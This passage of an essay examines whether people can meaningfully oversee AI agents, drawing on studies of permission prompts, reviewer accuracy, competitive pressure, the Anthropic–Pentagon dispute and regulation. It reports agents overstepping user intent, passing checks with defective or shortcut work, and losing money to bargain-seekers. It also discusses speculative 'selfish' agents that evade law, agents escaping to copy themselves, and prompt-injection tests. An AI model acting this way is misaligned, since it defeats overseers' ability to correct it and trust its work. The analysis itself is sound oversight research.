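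An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of this gap. The version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, a rate that would produce about 40 needless blocks in the example above. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

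Automated approval also has serious weaknesses. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment would still have gone through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on reviewers being more careful than most of the testers were.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

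None of these objections comes close to accounting for the difference between human review and the automated check. To match the check, people working on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

### What other experiments found

Human reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, over four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment.

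Some of the seven overreaching actions were hardly dangerous. For example, 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. They blocked the other six about 68% of the time. The setting also made their task unusually easy. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and answering all 18 took less than two and a half minutes on average. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so nobody had to stay alert through a long run of harmless prompts. Yan's results therefore suggest that people can police an agent to some extent, but they don't rule out that people fail when dangers are rare and prompts are technical.

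The number of prompts does not seem to fully explain why people approve overreach. In another group, an AI model handled eight of the 18 actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to a person. People in this group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who saw every prompt. The difference is small, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter.

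A different experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice faults in an agent's finished work. In it, 36 people who knew Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but failed one of the requirements. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases, or 39%, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

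Confidence was therefore almost useless as a warning sign of a missed defect. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Programming skill also seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If using agents seriously weakened people's ability to oversee them, we might expect frequent users to have done worse, but a sample of 36 is too small to rule out such an effect.

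Dissanayake and colleagues also included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is consistent with people checking more carefully after a failure and less carefully again after a single success.

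More hopefully, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Every group got this feedback, so the improvement may simply have come from getting used to the tasks. Even if the feedback did help, people who approve a harmful action at work may never find out that it was harmful.

Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not, on its own, do much to improve human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's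 requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Approval rates and plans

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and says that such a high rate suggests many are clicking by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this. If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only those will approve 99.9%. Real users reject 300 in every 10,000, so in this example most rejections must have other causes. Users may dislike the agent's approach or have changed their minds. Like the interruption rate, the approval rate doesn't show whether users caught the dangerous commands.

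The experiment is therefore better evidence than the approval rate, because the vendor planted a dangerous command and knew the right answer. Users' settings are also better evidence than the rate. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

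People do not necessarily choose these settings because they trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Prompts can also be nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. Approving a setup script, for instance, looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains.

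Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people review plans better than individual commands. They may do so because a plan is usually in ordinary language and arrives when the user is still thinking about what they want. There are also far fewer plans than commands, and one decision about a plan can settle dozens of later steps.

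But a rejection rate is no better than an approval rate at showing whether people catch dangerous actions. Users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the choice of database, so we would expect them to reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care. A fair test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice, as the vendor did with commands.

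In studies of developers, much of the effort goes into plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that some developers concentrate their supervision on the plan so that they have less to supervise later. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, finds that these developers control agents through planning and active supervision, and give them only a few tasks at a time. This is some of the better evidence against the view that approval inevitably becomes nominal. However, it describes how skilled developers worked in 2025, when agents needed more help, and it doesn't measure how many faults they caught.

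A good plan also guarantees little about what the agent will do. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the plan accurately reflected the agent's work, and they judged the output by how good the plan looked. Similarly, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit an agent's plan before it carried out everyday tasks such as currency transactions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite that study as finding that involving people in planning does not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

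### What a reviewer needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) set out four conditions for effective oversight of an agent. The first three are *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails, *observation* of its actions and assumptions as well as its output, and *control* over which tools and data it may use. Together they allow the fourth, timely *intervention*, such as pausing the agent or reversing what it has done. A permission prompt often provides little more than a chance to intervene. Passi and Singh think companies favor such prompts partly because adding a confirmation button is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

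Observing agents can take a lot of effort. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question. A person could have read all of them, but few people would read that much to check a piece of trivia.

A case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how an agent can pass an ordinary review while doing the work wrongly. Scientists at a computational biology laboratory were testing agents on data from an experiment that recorded how fruit flies moved as a light turned on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's standard method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly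 happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps. They knew how the calculation should work and had records of what the agent had done. They also had time to look, because their project was to evaluate agents. Neither approving the goal nor checking the final number would have revealed the problem. A biologist in the double role that Mitchell and colleagues describe, who just needed the average, would probably have accepted a plausible number.

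Even these scientists found the fault only after the run had finished. That did little harm in a test, where they could run the analysis again, but it would have been too late if the agent had sent a payment or deleted a database. To intervene effectively, they would have had to notice the missing step while the agent was still working. Passi and Singh consider this exceptionally difficult because plans change and information accumulates faster than people can interpret it.

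Where these conditions are missing, a company can easily misjudge how much autonomy its agents have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than the company's policy states. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that needs permission before each payment is at level 5. If the person always approves without looking, the agent behaves more like one at level 7, which acts and then informs someone.

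A person whose approval was only nominal may still be blamed when an agent fails. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", held responsible for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. They attribute part of the problem to market incentives, which often reward agents more for completing work smoothly than for doing it in a way people can inspect.

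## The case that competition removes people from the loop

Market incentives could also lead companies to remove the reviewer altogether. Review takes time and costs money. A company that lets its agents work without review can finish more work at a lower price, and its rivals then have to do the same or lose customers. The argument doesn't require anyone to believe that removing people is a good idea. A manager may want someone to check every change to the billing program but still end the checks because a competitor already has.

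Competitive pressure to remove reviewers is stronger when their approval is only nominal. If reviewers catch as few dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers did, a company that stops paying for review loses very little protection.

### From Singer to gradual disempowerment

Peter W. Singer, whom Mindell quotes to illustrate the myth of linear progress, made an early version of this argument about military robots in *Wired for War* (2009). Singer blamed policymakers as well as the technology. Mindell replies that nothing shows the removal of people to be a natural evolution, and experience in his field supports him. When he started at Woods Hole in the late 1980s, he and his colleagues were convinced that crewed submersibles would give way to remote vehicles and then to autonomous ones. Instead, the three kinds converged. Some newer vehicles switch between remote and autonomous operation, and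 the crewed submersible Alvin now runs software first designed for autonomous vehicles.

This answers the part of Singer's claim about technology, but not the part about policymakers. Competition can remove people from the loop if somebody gains by removing them, even if technology has no direction of its own. In most of Mindell's cases, nobody gains from removing people. For example, an oceanographic laboratory that stays in contact with its vehicles doesn't lose customers to one that lets them operate without contact.

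Airlines compete hard on cost, yet Mindell reports that some were backing away from automatic landing in favor of displays that guide pilots as they land by hand. This is a good counterexample to Singer's argument, although safety rules and the fear of a crash also limit how far airlines can cut pilot costs.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) includes a story, which Hendrycks labels speculative, about how competition might remove people from ordinary businesses. Companies use agents for more tasks as the agents become cheaper and more capable. At first people check the output carefully, but after months or years with nothing to correct, companies drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as a request for a new marketing campaign based on past successes. They also give the agents bank accounts and the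 power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes fall behind.

A company could drop the checks after a clean record even without a rival, but a clean record is weak evidence that the checks are unnecessary. If an agent has run 1,000 campaigns without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. A company can accept that rate if a failure means a dull advertisement, but not if it means bankruptcy.

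Hendrycks then argues that natural selection will influence which agents spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Agents meet all three, because companies adapt them to different uses, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever works.

Hendrycks expects selection to favor "selfish" agents, meaning agents whose behavior helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to get better results. An agent deeply entangled in a company's operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to be running a year later. If agents eventually design their own successors, people lose influence over those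 as well.

Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that we can't predict from them which traits will win. Hendrycks himself uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly because it was slow, unstable and insecure, while Chrome spread by giving people features they wanted. Selection served the users in that case, so much depends on whether buyers can see the trait that matters. Anyone can tell that a browser is slow, but a company may not find out for years that its agent has been discreetly breaking the law. Hendrycks accepts that coordination between companies and countries could stop the process, but thinks it would need to be on an unprecedented scale.

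Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming selfish agents. They use the title phrase to mean that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, with no sudden takeover. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on workers, for example, has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

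If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and people have less money and leverage to steer events. AI systems may also be more effective than people were at pursuing whatever an economy or state already rewards, including things that are bad for people. Trouble in one part of society then spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle to meet basic needs.

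The economic part of this argument depends largely on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and that payroll taxes and labor laws apply to employees but not to agents. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer people able to supervise the agents.

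Competition could remove people from the loop through decisions that each look reasonable. A manager who reviews an agent's plan to replace a department, for example, may approve it for sound business reasons. Having a person in the loop at every company would therefore not necessarily slow the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this account much as Mindell objected to Singer. Jedlička considers it technologically deterministic because its feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people react to what they expect a technology to do to them, and organizing against it can slow or reverse its spread. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

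The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on each system weaken the other systems that might have resisted, but opposition plays only a small part in their account. Jedlička doesn't show that opposition would succeed, and one of the social mechanisms he lists, lock-in, would make it harder to bring people back once companies had reorganized without them. Roland's door analogy also fits a race poorly, because a company that is free to stay outside may still go bankrupt when its rivals go in.

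### An example with two firms

Whether competition removes reviewers depends heavily on who bears the harm from accidents. Suppose two firms sell the same service using AI agents, and each chooses whether to keep human review. Dropping review saves a firm $3 million a year. If its rival keeps review, the firm also takes $2 million a year of the rival's profit, because the faster firm wins customers. But dropping review causes an average of $10 million a year in harm, counting years without accidents. The firm bears a share *f* of this harm through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and outsiders bear the rest.

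If both firms keep review, each gets 0. A firm that drops review while its rival keeps it gets 3 + 2 − 10*f*, so dropping is better when *f* is below 0.5. If the rival has already dropped review, the firm gets 3 − 10*f* by dropping it too and loses 2 by keeping it. Dropping is again better when *f* is below 0.5, so the firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

| Share of harm the firm bears | One firm drops review | Both drop review | Outsiders' loss if both drop | Likely result |
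|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | It gets −1, its rival −2 | −3 each | 8 | Both keep review |
| 0.4 | It gets +1, its rival −2 | −1 each | 12 | Both drop review and regret it |
| 0.2 | It gets +3, its rival −2 | +1 each | 16 | Both drop review and profit |

Between 0.3 and 0.5, both firms end up worse off than if both had kept review. They would welcome a law requiring it, since keeping it alone would put either firm at a disadvantage. Below 0.3, both firms gain and outsiders are harmed, so the firms would lobby against the same law. The result is equally bad for society in both ranges, because each firm that drops review saves 3 and causes 10 of harm, while the 2 of profit only moves from one firm to the other.

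Fiercer competition makes the problem worse. If dropping review moved 4 of profit instead of 2, it would pay at any *f* below 0.7.

The example assumes that the review works. Suppose instead that the reviewers approve almost everything, so that dropping them causes harm of only 2. Society then has a net gain of 1 for each firm that drops them. If an automated check replaces the reviewers and catches more than they did, the harm may even fall. Evidence that reviewers approve almost everything therefore suggests that firms are more likely to remove them, and that there is less reason to worry if they do.

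### What has happened at software companies

Software companies have adopted agents more widely than most, and their human approval of individual actions is disappearing quickly. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used automated approval by default, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic gave commercial reasons as well as safety. It said that Claude can work on a large task for hours when it isn't interrupted, and that business customers who use automated approval complete about 25% more pull requests. That figure may overstate the effect, because teams that choose automated approval may already have been delegating more work.

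Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules let any Python code run, which in practice allows almost any command.

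Automated approval adds a safeguard for people who had turned permission checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to competition. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has a mode in which an automated reviewer handles permissions. The companies copying each other could explain the similarity, but so could customers of both products disliking permission prompts.

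The two companies also compete on safety. Anthropic published a test it had commissioned, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models under automated approval, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's automated-review mode. Anthropic had an incentive to publish a flattering result, but a company advertises safety only if it expects customers to care about it. In the two-firm example, customers who care about safety raise *f*.

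The best evidence on what happens to reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a single mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within a year. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

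| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by another person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the extra work without it, although a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

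The firm did not make careful review faster, either. Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. Overall delays fell because a larger share of pull requests merged without a human comment. Late in the study, the firm began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

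The percentages in the table include pull requests that never merged, so they allow only a rough estimate for merged code. About 15 of every 100 pull requests never merged, and 32 had no human reviewer. Even if all 15 were among those 32, the other 17 would make up a fifth of the 85 that merged. So at least one merged change in five, and possibly more than one in three, had no human reviewer.

"No human reviewer" here means that nobody other than the author reviewed the pull request. By the end of the study, the firm labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the nominal author was the developer who had directed the agent. That developer may well have read the code, but a second person no longer checked it.

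He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to follow AI-authored code with a bug fix. He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. But a manager deciding whether to restore human review would probably see the same reassuring figures. Companies in Hendrycks's story are in this situation just before they remove the checks.

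So far, companies have mostly moved people to a later point in the process. Anthropic describes two customers, Adobe and Nuro, where engineers receive finished pull requests for review. At Nuro, the agents prepare them overnight. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people had begun to leave the reviewing role too. Reviewing finished work also suits code much better than it would suit an agent that sends payments.

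None of this shows a company losing business because it kept its reviewers, the central step in the argument from competition. The pressure at the firm He and colleagues studied came from an internal target that counted merged pull requests but did not measure how carefully anyone had read them. The firm was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. Its managers could also have set a target for review, as He and colleagues recommend.

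### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Rivalry between states might be harder to restrain than rivalry between companies, because no regulator has authority over states. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a supplier could insist on limits that the military didn't want.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

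Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

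Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, so the outcome may still change.

The dispute gives the argument from competition some support. A supplier refused to let its model run weapons without human involvement, and its largest potential military customer excluded the supplier. In the two-firm example, this would be like the government penalizing a firm for keeping human review, when it might otherwise have punished firms for dropping it.

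However, it is fairly weak evidence of a race between states. The reasons Reuters reported concern the reliability of American operations, not a rival army that had removed human control from its own weapons. The department was also demanding the right to decide how to use Claude, which is different from deciding to field weapons that nobody supervises. And Anthropic didn't give in, although refusing was very expensive.

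### How earlier safety races ended

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem with a known solution. They list American examples from the 19th and early 20th centuries, including steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. In each industry, companies could save money on safety while workers or customers suffered the consequences. Customers and workers couldn't easily tell which products and workplaces were safe, so the market didn't punish careless companies.

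Regulation ended these races by making companies bear the cost themselves. Governments can set standards and send inspectors, make companies liable for the harm they cause, or require labels and certificates that let buyers compare products. In the two-firm example, liability raises *f* directly. A rule that requires both firms to keep human review removes the option of dropping it, and some laws already require human oversight for certain uses of AI.

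Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, voluntarily disclosed a good deal, and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. By April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down, and Uber had sold its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was too early to know how these would affect it.

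They think safety caused much of this. For example, Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its license. Regulators otherwise intervened little, but every company knew it could lose its license.

Four companies are too few to settle the matter, and Waymo had funding from Google's parent company, which helps with both safety and survival. But the comparison shows that the least careful competitor doesn't always win. It is most relevant to agents whose failures are as visible as a car crash. For example, a customer who receives a wrong invoice knows which company sent it, and that company will probably have to correct it.

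Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation with social media. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on algorithmic recommendations. Regulators were slow to respond, partly because people can rarely trace a harm to a particular algorithm and researchers still disagree about the effects. The industry also lacked the century of safety standards that carmakers had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. A defect that reaches a product because nobody reviewed the code could easily resemble the social media case, since it may surface years later with several possible causes.

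They are less worried about races between countries, because a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race in nuclear power, where the danger was local and produced a strong backlash. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so this reasoning doesn't extend to the dispute over autonomous weapons.

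Their reply is weakest when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose the expected harm of 10 in the two-firm example is a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs 10,000. A firm worth 2,000 can lose only 2,000. Even if the law makes it fully liable, its expected loss is 2, its share *f* is 0.2, and it drops review. The firm would have to be worth at least 5,000 for full liability to make it keep review. If the disaster were a permanent loss of control, courts might no longer exist to award damages.

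Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem. A company could be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and then it would be little comfort that the company would eventually go out of business. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys the data on all of them. They answer that such concentrated power is a bigger danger than the accident, and that policy should spread AI among many companies and make society more resilient.

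That helps when the damage grows with the size of the company, as in their example, but not with an agent that could escape from a small company and copy itself elsewhere. Small companies have less to lose and can pay for less of the damage, and having more of them probably means more competition. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the escaping agent separately, as a misalignment problem, and rely on other defenses against it.

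Inspections and licenses suit very large harms better than liability does, because they apply before an accident and don't depend on what a company can pay. But regulators would have to know in advance which safeguards to require. In the garment industry, much of the push for fire-safety rules came from the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 people.

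## The case that the thesis is a design prescription

On the fourth reading of his thesis, Mindell is advising engineers on which safeguards work, not predicting what they will do. Regulators also need to know which safeguards work if they want to require them before an accident happens.

Mindell's own words support this reading. In his 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said that there is no natural kind of progress and that "it's up to us to choose" the kinds we want. Asked whether the future he hoped for was the likely one, he said he hoped so. People don't usually talk this way about something they consider inevitable. But he also called his case "an empirical argument" based on the previous 40 years of autonomous systems, which sounds more like a claim about how technology develops.

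### What each reading commits Mindell to

If the thesis is a law of history, it predicts that companies will eventually have people control their AI agents, whatever managers intend now. A lasting exception in important work would count against it. Nobody would need to campaign for human control, because companies would adopt it anyway.

If the thesis is a prescription, a company that runs its agents with nobody watching has ignored Mindell's advice but hasn't refuted him. Mindell then needs evidence that companies do better when they follow the advice, and he can't assure anyone that they will follow it.

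His two statements are compatible if the 40 years are a record of choices. Builders have put handrails on staircases for centuries, which is good evidence that handrails are useful. But a builder can still leave one out, and the staircase will be less safe.

Passi and Singh write that human oversight "will always be necessary for AI agents" because failure is a normal part of how agents work. This is a prescription, though it is easy to mistake for a prediction that agents will always have oversight. Much of their report concerns companies that don't provide it.

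### Why the record is not a law

Mindell's cases come mostly from extreme environments. A pattern found there will hold elsewhere only if its causes are also present. In the interview, Mindell suggests several causes, which apply to AI agents to very different degrees.

One reason to keep people in the loop is danger. Mindell says that when complex software controls dangerous machines, we still want people there to reduce the risk to human life. That would apply to an agent that adjusts hospital equipment, but less to one that handles invoices, since an invoicing error is unlikely to kill anyone.

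Another argument for keeping people involved is that engineers can't foresee everything. Mindell says that full autonomy assumes engineers have understood the task and the environment completely before the trip begins, whereas people on the spot notice things that nobody foresaw. The argument applies at least as strongly to an agent that accepts almost any goal. However, it only supports having good judgment available while the agent is working, and another AI model might supply some of it.

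Mindell also mentions taste, quoting the head of BMW, who said that people buy the company's cars because they like driving and that it would be crazy to cut them out of the loop. I doubt this reason applies to AI agents, since people probably don't buy them because they like answering permission prompts.

Mindell doesn't expect the pattern to hold everywhere, either. He predicted fully autonomous vehicles in places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are well controlled and change little. Software companies can easily create such conditions by giving an agent a copy of the billing program and access to nothing else. By Mindell's reasoning, full autonomy should work there. He would probably reply that most autonomous systems become valuable only when they operate close to people, and that an agent confined to a copy can't send a corrected invoice to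 a customer.

The claim that every machine has a human wrapper is not an adequate defense of the law. Suppose an employee starts an agent at 11 p.m. and goes to sleep, and by 7 a.m. it has changed the billing program and sent 300 invoices. The agent had a wrapper, because the employee chose its goal, engineers trained its model and customers received the results. But it had no overseer, because nobody was in a position to stop the invoices. The wrapper claim would be just as true if the employee had stayed up to check every invoice, or if the agent had emptied the company's bank account, so a manager can't use it to predict which of these outcomes to expect.

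### What failed attempts at full autonomy are evidence for

Mindell's best reply is that his thesis can guide design without being a law. If dozens of capable teams aimed for full autonomy and all of them ended up bringing people back in, a team starting today should plan for people from the beginning. The earlier teams' failures are evidence about what works, even though the next team could ignore it.

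The failures also all involved autonomy that worked in isolation but ran into trouble among other people. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that engineers had worked out 20 years earlier how to make an airplane take off, avoid weather and land by itself, but had barely begun to make one do so in crowded airspace, over people's heads and at a busy airport. An agent that writes to customers also has to work among people.

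A recent failure with an AI agent fits this pattern only in part. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office for a month. Claude lost money, partly because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive, and the business did much better. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

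As Mindell would expect, the agent had trouble with people who wanted bargains, and its developers limited its autonomy, partly by using another agent. Most of Mindell's teams couldn't do that, because the only good judgment available to them was human. Anthropic has since found that an automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. The historical record is therefore better evidence for limiting an agent's autonomy than for having a person do the limiting. Prescribing a human overseer requires evidence that people can oversee agents well under some realistic arrangement.

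### Three versions of the prescription

Governments, researchers and companies have written versions of this prescription for AI. Three prominent ones differ in what they prescribe and how binding they are.

| Document | What it asks for | Who has to act | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can monitor, interpret and override high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Yes, but not until December 2027 at the earliest |
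| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight | Developers, companies that use agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects | No |
| Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Models that stay under human control | Microsoft, when it trains its own models | No |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what it does, and they must stay alert to automation bias. This is close to Mindell's idea of autonomy that a person can turn up or down. But most of these requirements are for abilities, which an overseer can have without using. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically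 do all this at each decision.

The requirements will also take effect late and leave out many agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as justice or access to education. An agent that ranks university applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that corrects invoices probably would not, even if it ran on the same model and could do more damage.

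Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Claude's losses from the vending machine built up over a month of small decisions. A rule that lets someone override individual decisions is little help if none of them looks serious enough to override.

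The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore organized in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. It has no legal force, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight, least privilege, interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent), legibility and auditability. A company that followed all ten would have a layered system much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, in which the human overseer is one safeguard among several.

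Bengio and colleagues also point to a difficulty that didn't arise in Mindell's cases. Leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Keeping a person in the system could then mean having them check the automated reviewer instead of the agent. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them.

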